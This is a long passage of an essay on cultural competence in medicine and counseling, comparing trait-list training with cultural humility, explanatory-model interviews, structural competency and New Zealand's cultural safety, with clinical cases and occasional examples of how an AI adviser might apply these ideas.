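Using narrower groups in the lists would help somewhat. Only 25% of Korean Americans over 80 thought the patient should hear the diagnosis, compared with 52% of the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with Anglos favored telling the patient, compared with 60% of the rest. But a rule for the oldest Korean Americans would still be wrong for a quarter of them. The doctor would also have to find out which language a patient reads and whom they spend time with, when it would be quicker to ask how much the patient wants to know.

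Averages also go out of date. *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness* (2021) found that 23 of 26 older Korean Americans in New York said doctors should tell patients they have cancer. Such a small group of volunteers cannot show that opinion has changed since 1995, but their answers fit poorly with the majority view reported then. American doctors did change. Blackhall and colleagues cited a 1961 survey in which 90% of physicians did not tell patients they had cancer, and a 1979 repeat in which 97% made it their policy to tell them. An immigrant who wanted her family to hear the news first would have fitted in at an American hospital in 1961, but by 1979 the same wish looked like a cultural difference because doctors had changed their policy.

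Patients' views on disclosure can also depend on what the doctor would disclose. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural setting, found that 84% of patients thought patients should learn their diagnosis, but only 36% favored disclosing a poor prognosis. A list with a single entry for "truth telling" would be wrong about either the diagnosis or the prognosis.

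Blackhall and colleagues did not expect physicians to predict a particular patient's wishes from their figures. They recommended asking patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions, or prefer that their family handle this. Other writers have been less careful with the same kind of finding. Stanford University's *Delivery of Care*, a teaching page, states that Koreans "often believe" that only the family should learn of a terminal diagnosis. This is a defensible summary of the 1995 survey, but students who read it will not guess how evenly the respondents split.

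### The defenders' replies

Defenders answer that the critics are attacking something the founders never proposed. The warnings in Cross and colleagues' monograph give this answer considerable support. When Kleinman and Benson's article reached an email list for specialists, an anthropologist from Switzerland wrote that Kleinman had made "a bit of a straw man." Most teachers today also reject the crude view. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Cultural Competencies in Nursing Education*, 84% of nursing educators disagreed that knowing a person's culture makes it unnecessary to assess their personal preferences.

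What trainers teach can differ from what they believe. Every session Jenks attended included a warning against assumptions. At one, nurses also received lists for "Asians," "Latinos" and "Middle-Easterners," with a warning against stereotyping at the bottom of each page. At another, a quiz included the lesson that knowledge of a group cannot predict what a patient believes, followed by a question about why Asian cultures resist surgery. One trainer said that nurses should ask a Mexican colleague about the size of her family rather than assume it was large. The colleague had six siblings, all with children, and the room laughed. The trainer meant to teach the nurses to ask, but the colleague's answer also matched the stereotype.

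Another anthropologist on the email list explained that this keeps happening because trainers often get only an hour or two and clinicians are used to concrete facts. A consultant reported requests for two or three pages of do's and don'ts on each cultural group. So the warnings were sincere, but the training format worked against them.

Defenders also reply that bad teaching does not refute the aim. A poor pharmacology course doesn't show that clinicians shouldn't learn about drugs, and Tervalon and Murray-García themselves thought it critically important to teach health beliefs and practices. Ignorance of them can even lead to the nurse's mistake. *Understanding Attitudes, Social Norms, and Behaviors of a Cohort of Post-Operative Nurses* reports that the nurses had all learned to "treat all patients the same," and warns that a nurse from a stoic culture may see screaming as an inappropriate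 response to pain. Dropping groups from the curriculum can also draw political objections. When organizers of a student health conference in Los Angeles left out a talk on Native American health, a Native American association complained. The organizers replied that the point was to treat all patients well, but the conference had sessions on African American, Latino and Asian-Pacific Islander health.

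Buchtel (2014), in *Cultural sensitivity or cultural stereotyping?*, tested how such teaching affects students. Those who took a class in cultural psychology became more culturally aware, but those with lower grades also came to endorse more stereotypes that the research did not support. The students were not clinicians, and weaker students may differ from stronger ones in other ways. But the result suggests that a lesson that informs some people can mislead others, which is a worry when the training is compulsory. It also makes the nurse's story more believable, whatever her teacher said.

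The third reply is that the critics have frightened clinicians away from culture altogether. The best evidence is in the Australian interviews with doctors who supervise trainees, *Cultural competency training of GP Registrars*. Nine of the 14 doctors were wary of stereotyping and preferred not to rely on prior knowledge of a patient's culture. They often waited for a sign of trouble, such as a patient coming back for the fourth time with the same minor infection. Some were surprised by how many of their patients were Aboriginal once an accreditation rule made them ask. The researchers pointed out that patients who feel badly served may go elsewhere, so the doctor never sees a sign of trouble.

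The supervisors who did use cultural knowledge also worried about stereotyping, but they prepared more. One referred diabetic patients to dietitians who spoke their language. But one supervisor who had attended workshops on Aboriginal patients said the workshops left him expecting a stereotype and feeling that he already knew the patient. The sample was small and probably leaned toward doctors interested in the subject, so avoidance may be more common among their colleagues.

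The critics are only partly to blame for this fear. For *Professional Uncertainty and Disempowerment Responding to Ethnic Diversity in Health Care* (2007), Kai, Beavan and colleagues held 18 discussion groups with 106 British health professionals. *Understanding Health Care Workers' Anxieties in a Diversifying World*, a commentary on the study, concluded that some of these professionals felt disempowered by what they knew about cultural diversity. A clinician who has read a long list of ways to give offense may decide it is safer to say nothing.

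### Which criticisms survive

Much of what schools, publishers and hospitals produced in the name of cultural competence did treat culture as fixed, as critics charge, although the founders' own work did not. Defenders can fairly ask critics to judge the idea by its best version. But legislators and accrediting bodies required the training for whole professions, and most people took a version short enough to fit into an afternoon.

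The point about variation within groups is stronger, because it does not depend on bad teaching. Blackhall's interviewers worked carefully and found large differences between groups, yet a rule based on their results would still have been wrong for nearly half of one group. This counts against ever using knowledge about a group to decide what a patient wants, but not against using it to decide what to ask.

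Culture is sometimes the explanation, as it was for the bruises from coining. But work, money and transport explain missed appointments in every ethnic group, so the objection about blaming culture is still a good reason for clinicians to ask about these first. Kleinman and Benson thought that asking about ongoing stresses in the father's life would have prevented the misunderstanding.

Treating patients as individuals does not answer the objection about power. Jenks found that many trainers had accepted the criticism of trait lists and now taught students to be open-minded and treat each patient as a separate case. But they still taught little about why some patients had worse jobs, insurance and care. An open-minded clinician might have learned about the bus driver's shifts and still had no evening appointment to offer him. Structural competency, the ability to see how work, money and institutions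 produce problems that appear cultural, was meant to fill this gap.

Sue and colleagues had already asked counselors to examine how their heritage shaped what they considered normal, but courses reduced this to a conversation about home remedies. The reversal on cancer would make a better exercise in examining medicine's own culture, because doctors would see that their profession held the opposite view within living memory.

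An AI adviser may have learned trait lists from the same textbooks and web pages, so its developers need to check whether it applies them to users. Suppose a woman writes that her 82-year-old Korean father has advanced cancer, and she asks whether the doctors should tell him. Blackhall's figures give the AI good reason to mention that some patients want their family to hear such news first, but not to assume that her father does. The AI could suggest that she or the doctor ask him, before anyone discusses the results, how much he wants to know and who should make the decisions.

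## The case for asking instead of assuming

Tervalon and Murray-García wanted training to produce doctors who keep asking their patients questions and checking their own assumptions, not more nurses who trust what they learned in a course over a patient's moans.

### Why mastery was the wrong goal

In most of medicine, students become competent by mastering a limited body of knowledge and prove it by passing exams. In *Cultural humility versus cultural competence*, Tervalon and Murray-García argued that this goal does not suit culture, partly because there is no limit to what a student could learn. They cited the psychologist Charles Ridley's example of a patient who is a Mexican American, a man, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. A course on Mexican Americans covers one of these eight identities. Even eight courses would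 not tell a doctor how the identities combine in this man, or which of them affects his illness. If he keeps forgetting his pills, his night classes may be the reason, and the doctor can learn that only from him.

A goal that students can reach gives them a reason to stop learning. A doctor who has passed the exam is less likely to check whether what they learned applies to the next patient.

Tervalon and Murray-García also thought that attitudes caused more bad care than ignorance did. They cited the emergency department that gave Latino patients less pain relief, and a study of eye disease in which African Americans were twice as likely to go blind from diseases such as glaucoma but half as likely to receive procedures that could save their sight. The eye study is weaker evidence about doctors' attitudes, because some patients may have had no eye specialist nearby. But teaching doctors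 more about African American customs seems unlikely to fix that disparity.

The proposal for cultural humility replaced the goal of mastery with a process that has no end point. Trainees would think about their own backgrounds and look for racism, class prejudice and homophobia in how they treat patients. Teachers already used journals, small-group discussions and videotapes of residents with their patients for this purpose. A humble doctor should also be able to admit not knowing something and then find someone who does.

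Doctors would also give up some control of the conversation. In one study that Tervalon and Murray-García cited, doctors asked more than 90% of the questions. In another, poor and minority patients wanted as much information as other patients but received less. Patient-focused interviewing is meant to correct this imbalance of power. The doctor controls the interview less, lets the patient tell the story of the illness, and learns from the patient how much culture has to do with it. Doctors who work this way do not need to master every group's beliefs beforehand.

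The same attitude was supposed to extend beyond the consulting room. Trainees would work with community organizations as partners and accept that people outside the hospital may know more about a neighborhood's health. Hospitals and medical schools would also have to examine their own practices. For example, a school that teaches students not to use a patient's children as interpreters should check whether its own hospital provides other interpreters.

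### The part that later summaries leave out

Tervalon and Murray-García wrote that they were "in no way" discounting the value of knowing as much as possible about a community's health practices. They wanted doctors to keep acquiring this knowledge while also examining themselves. The "versus" in their title is misleading, because they described humility as a better account of what competence should mean. Cross and colleagues had already described a competent agency as one that keeps examining itself and adding to its knowledge, so the two positions were closer than their later followers often suggest.

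Some later summaries dropped this point. Under the heading "Humility over competence," MacKenzie and Hatala (2019), in *Addressing culture within healthcare settings*, listed three dimensions: lifelong learning with self-reflection, challenging imbalances of power, and holding institutions accountable. "Lifelong learning" could include learning about patients' communities, but they contrasted humility with a focus on expert knowledge of other cultures. Gottlieb's three principles for social workers were self-awareness, openness to being taught, and attention to social systems. Under the second, social workers try to see cultures as their clients do instead of relying on their own prior understanding.

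A humble professional can still need prior knowledge, although a reader of either summary could conclude otherwise. The Vietnamese boy in juvenile detention, for example, explained his bruises only after someone who knew about coining described it to him.

### Questions about the illness

Anthropologists had worked out what to ask patients twenty years before anyone in medicine wrote about cultural humility. In *Culture, Illness, and Care*, Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good (1978) distinguished disease (what has gone wrong in the body or mind) from illness (how the person experiences and interprets it). They wanted doctors to learn each patient's explanatory model, the patient's account of what the illness is, what caused it, how it will go and what should be done.

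A doctor can ask the patient eight questions. The first five are what the patient thinks caused the problem, why it started when it did, what it does to them, how severe it is and how long it will last, and what treatment they think they should receive. The other three are what results they most hope for, what main problems the sickness has caused, and what they fear most about it. Patients often hesitate to answer, so the doctor may need to ask more than once.

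One of their cases shows why a doctor might ask these questions of anyone. It involved a belief that no course on ethnic groups would have covered. A 60-year-old white Protestant grandmother was recovering at Massachusetts General Hospital from heart failure, which had filled her lungs with fluid. She kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed, and she became angry when the staff told her to stop. They thought her behavior bizarre and called in a psychiatrist, who asked her to explain it. She said that her father and husband were plumbers and that the doctors had told her she had "water in the lungs." She pictured two pipes running from her chest, one to the mouth and one to the urethra, and she was trying to help by emptying them. She stopped once the staff explained the anatomy with diagrams.

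After asking, the doctor explains the medical view in plain words, compares it openly with the patient's, and negotiates where they differ. Some differences do not need to be resolved. If a patient will take an antibiotic but also wants to wear an amulet, *Culture, Illness, and Care* advises the doctor to understand the belief and leave it alone. But some patients classify illnesses and remedies as "hot" or "cold," whatever their actual temperature, and may refuse penicillin for a hot disease because they consider it a hot remedy. The doctor then has to find a way to "neutralize" the penicillin in the patient's own terms or try to change the patient's mind, which is much harder.

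### From eight questions to a standard interview

Kleinman later saw clinicians misuse his questions. With Benson, he complained that they treated an explanatory model like a blood test result and used it to end the conversation. A doctor might write "believes illness is caused by wind" in the chart and then carry on exactly as before. Kleinman and Benson therefore made the questions one part of a longer inquiry, which they called a "mini-ethnography." Ethnography is the anthropologist's method of describing life in a particular place as the people there understand it. Their version has six steps and revises an outline from the 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual:

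1. Ask about the patient's ethnic identity, and whether it matters to them.
2. Find out what is at stake for the patient and family, such as a relationship, money, a religious commitment or life itself.
3. Learn the story of the illness through questions about the patient's explanatory model.
4. Ask about continuing stresses and sources of support, such as work, debts and relatives.
5. Consider how the clinician's own background and the customs of medicine affect the relationship.
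6. Check whether paying attention to culture is helping this patient, and whether it is doing any harm.

The order of the steps matters less than what the clinician treats as unknown. In the first step, the clinician doesn't assume even that ethnicity matters to the patient. A patient may say that being Korean means a great deal to her at church and nothing in a hospital. In the fifth step, the clinician examines medicine itself, including its tendency to use more technology than a patient needs. For clinicians too busy for all six steps, Kleinman and Benson recommended routinely asking one question about what matters most to the patient in the illness and its treatment.

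Psychiatry has since adopted a standard version, the Cultural Formulation Interview, as part of the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5. *An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview* describes its 16 questions, which are printed beside instructions for the clinician. The clinician asks how the patient would describe the problem to family or friends, what they think is causing it, and which parts of their background or identity matter most to them. Later questions cover what the patient has already tried and what help they want now. At the end, the clinician asks whether the patient worries that the two of them might misunderstand each other because of their different backgrounds.

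Clinicians can also use 12 supplementary modules and a version of the Cultural Formulation Interview for relatives and friends (Aggarwal, Jiménez-Solomon and colleagues, 2016, *The Core and Informant Cultural Formulation Interviews in DSM-5*). This version is useful when a patient is too ill to explain much, or when the family has a different explanation.

The interview is based on a looser idea of culture than a trait list is. The American Psychiatric Association's *Cultural Formulation*, the chapter that accompanies it, says that cultures are open systems that keep changing and that most people form an identity from several of them. The clinician therefore asks which parts matter to the patient instead of inferring them from an intake form.

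Aggarwal, DeSilva and Lewis-Fernández (2018) summarized a field trial of the core interview in six countries with 318 patients, 75 clinicians and 86 relatives. The trial found the interview feasible, acceptable and clinically useful. These are good reasons to try it, but they don't show that it helps patients recover faster.

### Miss Lin

Kleinman and Benson described Miss Lin, a 24-year-old graduate student from China who developed palpitations, shortness of breath, dizziness, fatigue and headaches in the United States. Medical tests found no cause. A psychiatrist diagnosed a mixture of depression and anxiety, and she began antidepressants and cognitive behavioral therapy. Over six weeks she improved, though some symptoms remained. Then she dropped out of treatment and refused any further contact with doctors.

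An anthropologist found out why Miss Lin was avoiding her doctors. They kept using the terms "anxiety disorder" and "depressive disorder." Her family in Beijing was so ashamed of a cousin's hospitalization for chronic mental illness that she could not conceive of having a mental disorder herself. She said people in China would call her condition stress-related or neurasthenia, an old diagnosis that means roughly exhaustion of the nerves. At the anthropologist's urging, the clinicians approached her again using that term.

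The clinicians could have learned from a trait list that mental illness carries a stigma in many Chinese families. But they would not have learned about the patient's cousin, and the list would have misled them about other patients, since many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression. The explanatory-model question "What do you call this problem?" might have brought up the difficulty at the first appointment. It might also have failed, because a frightened patient may not tell a clinician about her family until she trusts them.

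Kleinman and Benson reported that using the patient's term, "neurasthenia," restored the relationship and let treatment continue, but they called the case unsettled. They expected some physicians to find it unacceptable to replace the official term with a patient's. A doctor might reasonably worry that doing so hides the real diagnosis from the patient.

An earlier case suggests that a doctor can be open about a diagnosis and treat the patient successfully without insisting that the patient accept it. *Culture, Illness, and Care* describes a 33-year-old Chinese man in Boston who was tired, dizzy and losing weight. He attributed this to "wind" and "not enough blood," and agreed to see a psychiatrist only if he received medication. The psychiatrist listened to his explanation, then explained in detail how psychiatrists understand depression. The man took antidepressants and recovered completely.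 He remained sure that he had never had a mental illness, and suggested that antidepressants might work against wind.

### Letting the client rate the counselor

Counselors took up humility partly because they had trouble measuring competence. An article from the American Counseling Association reports that counselors typically rate their own multicultural competence much higher than their clients do. A counselor who thinks highly of their own skill puts less effort into improving it and is less likely to notice when a client disagrees.

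Hook, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural humility*, developed a 12-item scale on which clients rate their therapist by marking how strongly they agree with each item. They defined cultural humility as an attitude focused on the other person instead of oneself, with respect for the client's cultural background and no sense of superiority toward it. Vandament (2018), in *Relationships Among White Supervisor Cultural Humility and Cultural Missed Opportunities*, reprinted the items in a version for therapists of color to rate white supervisors. Seven items are favorable, such as "is open-minded" and "asks questions when he/she is uncertain," and five are unfavorable, such as "makes assumptions about me" and "is a know-it-all." People answer with the core aspects of their own background in mind, so a client may be thinking of her religion while the therapist is thinking of her race.

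Cultural humility is one of three parts of multicultural orientation, a framework therapists can use with any kind of psychotherapy. Humility is the underlying attitude, and the other two parts describe how therapists should express it in a session. In *The Multicultural Orientation Framework*, Davis, DeBlaere and colleagues objected that the word "competence" suggests an endpoint. They thought good work across cultures depends on how therapists handle what they do not know, as well as on what they know.

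Cultural opportunities are moments when a therapist could explore a client's beliefs, values or identity. Davis and colleagues imagined a white woman in her thirties who comes to therapy with depression and mentions that she grew up in Tennessee with a single mother. The therapist could ask what growing up in Tennessee means to her, or how her mother's situation shaped her views of men, women and money. The example shows that the framework is not only for minority clients.

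Cultural comfort is a therapist's ease in having such conversations. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the same client has a lesbian Latina therapist, who might avoid the subject of religion because she fears hearing disapproval of people like herself. They suggested that she discuss this fear with a supervisor so that it does not limit what the client can talk about.

A missed cultural opportunity is a chance to explore a client's culture that the therapist ignores or avoids. For an experiment described in *Cultural Opportunities in Psychotherapy*, researchers made videos of a simulated session with a Muslim client. The therapist explored religious themes in some videos and passed over chances to do so in others. Therapists can easily overlook such omissions, because if they never ask about religion, they may never learn that it mattered to the client.

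Clients rate missed opportunities on four items, such as whether the therapist avoided topics related to their background. All four measure too little discussion of culture, so they would not have detected the problem with the therapist in Queens who, her patient complained, wanted to talk about nothing else. A therapist guided only by these items could learn to bring up culture too often.

### Objections to humility

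Critics complain that humility is vague and hard to teach. *Integrating Cultural Humility into the Medical Education Curriculum* (2021) describes its basic elements as still "challenging to teach" and not yet widely adopted, more than 20 years after the idea appeared. Tervalon and Murray-García had expected that humility would be hard to measure, and they proposed combining ordinary tests and surveys with observation, trainees' journals and comments from the community.

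Others have tried to break humility down into specific actions. In *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) propose teaching therapists to recognize and respond to certain moments. If a client mentions a family custom, for instance, the therapist explores it. If the therapist has said something insensitive, they acknowledge it and try to repair the damage. Trainees can practice this with recordings and feedback, although Boswell and colleagues said it was an open question whether everyone can learn these skills.

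This reply works better for asking than for humility. A supervisor can check whether a trainee asked the 16 questions, but not whether the trainee wanted to know the answers. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that Hook's scale measures how a therapist treats the client, not whether the therapist sees their own limits accurately. They also thought a manual would go against the spirit of the framework, but without one the framework is harder to teach. Some researchers still have practitioners rate themselves. *Cultural Humility and Recovery-Promoting Competencies Among Mental Health Practitioners*, a 2026 study, measured humility with nine self-report items, on which practitioners who overestimate their own humility would score well.

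Asking can also burden the patient with educating the professional. Someone who has to explain Ramadan to every new doctor may get tired of it, and may be paying for the appointment. The therapists interviewed for *Mental Health Providers' Attitudes, Norms, and Beliefs About Cultural Humility* (Bauer, Balaraman and Gilmore, 2025) worried about making a client feel like a "spokesperson" for a group.

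Clinicians can best avoid burdening patients with questions by asking about the person and learning about the group elsewhere. Kleinman and Benson pointed out that clinicians using their approach ask what the patient calls the problem, not what Mexicans call it. According to the American Counseling Association article, clients are likewise not responsible for teaching counselors about their cultural identities, though a counselor still needs to hear how culture affects a particular client. A doctor can read about Ramadan in advance and then ask only whether this patient plans to fast. Without such background knowledge, which some summaries of cultural humility leave out, asking would burden patients.

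Clients sometimes offer information that a counselor could not have found by reading. In that article, a counselor who had worked in Alaska Native clinics recalls that he was taught in training that Native people find direct eye contact disrespectful. Two clients independently told him they thought the custom of avoiding it came from white colonizers, who had taught their ancestors to be submissive. Both preferred more eye contact.

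Questions about culture can also make people feel singled out. Kleinman and Benson thought that perhaps the most serious side effect of attention to cultural difference was that patients may find it intrusive or stigmatizing. A clinician who asks only patients with foreign names about their beliefs is already stereotyping them.

*An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview* argues that culture affects the care of every patient, including those who share the clinician's ethnicity, so the interview belongs in any thorough psychiatric assessment. Asking everyone avoids unfairly singling out some patients, but an immigrant whom strangers often ask where she is "really" from may still hear a question about her background differently from a patient whose family has always lived nearby. The clinician can reduce the risk that she feels singled out by explaining that every patient gets the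 same questions and by letting her decline to answer.

Not discussing culture can also harm patients. Aggarwal and other researchers quoted in Psychiatric News (2022) suggested that some patients of color may leave mental health treatment partly because they think the clinician misunderstands them and nobody discusses their cultural differences. Their suggestion doesn't establish how often asking would have kept someone in treatment.

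An adviser can show humility without changing the advice. A doctor may ask the right questions, listen warmly, and still prescribe the drug that the patient has just said she cannot afford. The patient might still give him a high score for humility, because none of the 12 items on Hook's scale concerns whether the adviser changed anything after listening.

Sometimes an adviser should ask what a person believes and still give the same advice. *Culture, Illness, and Care* describes a 26-year-old Guatemalan woman with a severe bowel disease, whose doctors fed her through a vein and allowed her no food by mouth. She grew angry and withdrawn. She believed her fiancé's sister had bewitched her, and that the doctors had stopped her meals because they expected her to die. She had kept this to herself for fear of ridicule. A psychiatrist encouraged her to explain, treated her ideas with respect and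 told her he did not share them. Once she heard the doctors had not given up on her, she cooperated with the same treatment.

A doctor whose advice stays the same after asking questions may still have listened, provided a different answer could have changed it. A doctor who would have looked for a cheaper drug if the patient had mentioned cost is using the answer, even when cost turns out not to be a problem. This is why the 1978 method follows its questions with comparison and negotiation. But negotiation only covers what the doctor can change, which may not include a drug's price.

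### What stops practitioners from asking

Bauer and colleagues interviewed 16 American mental health providers about using cultural humility in their work. Nearly all knew the idea and approved of it. Ten said they were highly motivated to practice it but less confident, and only two were highly confident. All 16 had volunteered for interviews on the subject, so other providers are probably less keen.

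Some therapists were unsure how to begin because they did not know which terms to use and feared offending clients or prompting them to look for a therapist from their own background. Most described these harms as possibilities rather than things they had seen. Others had trouble with what clients told them. One struggled to remain professional with men who held openly sexist views, since it is harder to be curious about a client's values when they are directed against the therapist.

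More of the obstacles came from employers and supervisors. One provider said that her agency would be happy for her to take a course but would not pay for it or reduce her caseload. Another called the training at several agencies "performative," because nobody had to look at their own biases. Some supervisors never mentioned culture, and others did so only after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. One trainee's supervisor told her to follow the treatment module exactly, and the trainee planned not to challenge this until she became a supervisor herself. When a client was in danger, questions about culture could seem like an afterthought.

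An AI adviser has no client quota, but it could be as unsure as the providers about how to ask. Support from above made a large difference to the providers. Ten of the 16 said they would rate their motivation at 10 out of 10 if their agencies, supervisors and professional organizations backed them. Even a therapist who becomes more curious on her own can't reduce her caseload herself.

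## The case for changing institutions and letting patients judge

The therapists whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed found it hard to practice humility without their employers' support, and the father in California needed an evening appointment more than a curious doctor. Two other approaches start from problems like these. Structural competency, from American medicine, deals with causes outside the consulting room. Cultural safety, from nursing in New Zealand, has the person served judge whether the care was respectful. Supporters of both think a clinician can know a lot about a group and be sincerely humble, yet still serve its members badly.

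### Why Mrs. Jones is late

American medical students often learn about culture from short invented cases. In one, Mrs. Jones, an African American woman in her mid-60s, comes late to her appointment and refuses to take her blood pressure medication as prescribed. A student trained in cultural competence might ask about her background and her attitude to medication. In *Structural competency*, Metzl and Hansen (2014) wanted students to find out other things too, such as where the nearest bus stop is, whether she gets a brand-name drug or a cheaper generic, and how much time insurer and hospital rules let the doctor spend with her.

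Metzl and Hansen, both psychiatrists, defined structural competency as the trained ability to see how symptoms, attitudes and diseases can also result from earlier decisions in areas such as health care, food supply, zoning and roads. They divided it into five skills. Clinicians should recognize what shapes the appointment, learn from other disciplines how to describe conditions outside the clinic, and restate "cultural" problems in those terms. They should also study and design remedies, and know the limits of their own expertise, a skill Metzl and Hansen called structural humility.

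Some remedies are practical. Medical students in Tennessee noticed that poor and minority patients were not taking their medicines after meals as instructed. The patients had to travel more than two hours to reach a grocery store, so the students started a business that sent refrigerated food trucks to their neighborhoods. Health Leads put desks in clinic waiting rooms, where volunteers filled doctors' prescriptions for food assistance or help with heating bills.

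The main objection is that doctors can't do much about bus routes or drug prices. Metzl and Hansen cited a survey in which 85% of primary care providers and pediatricians agreed that unmet social needs were directly making Americans' health worse, but the providers doubted they could meet those needs. A seminar on zoning might only add to their frustration. Metzl and Hansen agreed that clinicians understandably feel they have little control, but argued that understanding the causes is a first step toward changing them.

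This answer is only partly convincing, since a clinic without a Health Leads desk has nobody to fill the prescription for food. But even without a change in the law, a doctor who learns that Mrs. Jones can't afford her pills can often prescribe cheaper ones, and one who learns about the bus can offer a telephone appointment.

Structural explanations can also become stereotypes. The case gives Mrs. Jones's race and age but not her income. She may have a car and good insurance, and be refusing the pills because they make her dizzy. A doctor who assumes she is poor because she is African American makes the same kind of mistake as one who assumes she distrusts doctors.

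### The patient as judge

Irihapeti Ramsden, a Māori nurse, taught nursing students near Wellington in the 1980s. In her thesis, *Cultural Safety and Nursing Education* (2002), she recalled that her early classes on racism and history went so badly that at one point only three students attended. The others thought nurses cared for everyone regardless of who they were, so they did not see how the subject related to nursing. They came back when she began to teach from cases on the wards.

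A Māori woman lay unconscious in intensive care after a parasitic cyst burst in her abdomen. The surgeons around her bed talked about her failure to attend clinics and implied that she had brought much of the trouble on herself. Ramsden and a student then read in her notes that she was raising eight children alone, some of them preschool grandchildren, and working a small piece of land with sheep. She had also once phoned to apologize for missing a clinic. Anyone who read the hospital's files could have understood why she had stayed away, without knowing anything about Māori customs.

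Ramsden used cases like this to develop four objectives for training. Nurses and midwives should not blame people for circumstances that history produced. They should examine the attitudes they bring to each new patient, and be flexible toward people who differ from them. The fourth objective was a workforce that was culturally safe "as defined by the people they serve." A first-year Māori student introduced the term "cultural safety" at a national meeting in 1988, after listening to the professionals discuss legal, ethical and clinical safety.

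A nurse who practices cultural humility may still be the only one judging how humble she is. Hook's scale lets clients rate their therapist's humility, but it is a research instrument. New Zealand's regulators, by contrast, wrote cultural safety into professional standards. *Implementing a cultural safety training plan across medical colleges* (Simmonds, Marett and Murton, 2026) lists what cultural safety requires of doctors in specialist training: examining their biases, correcting imbalances of power, committing to change, and letting the people receiving care decide whether it is safe.

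Curtis, Loring and colleagues (2025), in *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health*, write that self-reflection is not enough. A clinician also needs to collect feedback from patients, colleagues and staff, compare patients' results by ethnicity, make a change, and check whether it worked. The comparison matters because satisfied patients may not know that others got better treatment.

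A campaign against infant deaths shows what can happen when members of a community design the service. In the 1980s New Zealand had some of the world's highest rates of sudden unexpected death in infancy. National campaigns warned parents about several risks, including smoking and sharing a bed with the baby. Among non-Māori families, deaths fell from almost 4 per 1,000 babies to 1.6, but among Māori families they fell only from 7.4 to 6.9. Many Māori parents kept sharing a bed with their babies. In 2008 a Māori team began giving families small portable sleeping pods, often woven from flax, that let a baby sleep safely on the parents' bed. By 2015 the Māori rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000.

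Ben Gray, who teaches general practice at the University of Otago, calls this a clear case of culturally safe care saving lives. The figures alone do not prove it, because the team also ran education campaigns and other things may have changed between 2008 and 2015. But the pods are a good example of respecting a custom without denying that it was dangerous.

### Objections to cultural safety

The main objection is that patients can judge some parts of their care much better than others. A patient knows whether a nurse belittled her, but usually not whether the dose was right. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so someone has to decide who speaks for it. In the 1990s a New Zealand nursing tutor said he had lost his job for being "culturally unsafe," and complained that those who applied the label were hardly accountable to anyone. Public opposition led to a parliamentary inquiry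 into how nursing schools taught cultural safety.

Cultural safety is also hard to teach and measure. Ramsden complained that some schools tested nursing students on Māori prayers, songs and dances, which is close to the trait lists that critics attacked in America. Moana Jackson, whom she interviewed, wanted nurses to treat his mother properly when she was ill and did not particularly want them to sing Māori songs. In 2025, Curtis and colleagues found that most training called "cultural safety" still taught about other cultures and not about power. They also thought the available measures relied too heavily on self-assessment.

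Some politicians object to the whole idea of cultural safety. In 2026 the Nursing Council of New Zealand issued guidance that put more emphasis on Māori health, and soon afterwards proposed similar duties in a draft code of conduct. Todd Stephenson, a member of parliament, replied that need, not race, should determine health services (Kaitiaki, *‘Breath of life’ for kawa whakaruruhau*, 2026). The health minister, Simeon Brown, called cultural safety an "ideological agenda." He did not renew the appointments of the Medical Council's chair and deputy chair, and he linked this to the council's consultation on cultural safety and Māori health. The Royal Australasian College of Physicians answered in *Cultural safety is clinical practice* (2026) that such remarks could undermine patient care.

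A hospital that aims to treat patients according to need may not notice that it is failing to do so unless it compares ethnic groups. Gray cites a study of weight-loss surgery in public hospitals in one New Zealand district. After adjusting for age, sex, body mass index, other illnesses and deprivation, Māori were 47% less likely than Europeans to have the operation, and Pacific people 70% less likely. The figures don't show whether doctors offered the surgery less often or patients declined it more often, but they give the hospitals a reason to find out, which the total number of operations would not have done.

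### Medicine's "culture of no culture"

Ramsden described a nurse who told the next shift that a Samoan patient had received more than twenty visitors that morning, all claiming to be family. The nurse rolled her eyes and sighed. Most second-year students agreed with the nurse when Ramsden discussed the case in class. They could easily see that the Samoan idea of family was cultural, but not that the ward's was too, because they took the ward's idea to be what the word meant.

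In 2003 the anthropologist Janelle Taylor described medicine as having a "culture of no culture," a phrase Sharon Traweek had first used about physicists. Doctors tend to think of their own knowledge as simply true, and of culture as something patients have. Taylor did not argue that medical knowledge was false. A doctor can be right about a patient's blood pressure and still follow custom in deciding how long appointments last, who hears the results, or how many relatives may sit by the bed.

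Teaching doctors about other cultures can even strengthen this belief. *Truth telling and truth witnessing*, a study of a program that brought Aboriginal Elders together with non-Aboriginal researchers in Australia, argues that training focused on understanding Aboriginal people reinforces the dominant culture as the norm. Curtis and colleagues make a similar point about New Zealand, where they say white British colonial culture shaped the health system. The system often suits people who share that culture, so they have little reason to notice the culture's influence.

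An AI adviser can have the same problem. Suppose a 24-year-old woman asks whether to accept a job abroad when her parents want her to stay at home. If the AI tells her to set boundaries with her parents and do what makes her happy, it has taken a position on what adult children owe their parents. Adding "family may be important in your culture" would not make the answer neutral, because it would present her parents' view as cultural and the AI's own as common sense.

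### How European psychiatry combines the positions

The European Psychiatric Association (EPA) published new guidance on training in May 2026, replacing advice from 2015. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026) is based on ten reviews and five conceptual articles. It keeps cultural competence as the name for the whole subject and adds cultural humility and structural competence to its elements. Clinicians still learn how culture affects the way people experience and describe illness. They should also treat patients as experts on their own experience and understand how conditions such as housing and immigration status affect mental health.

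One of the reviews, which covered 37 training programs for mental health providers, suggests why the addition was needed. Of those programs, 65% dealt with race or ethnicity, but fewer than 14% dealt with socioeconomic status. A psychiatrist could have completed most of them without learning to ask whether a patient could afford further appointments.

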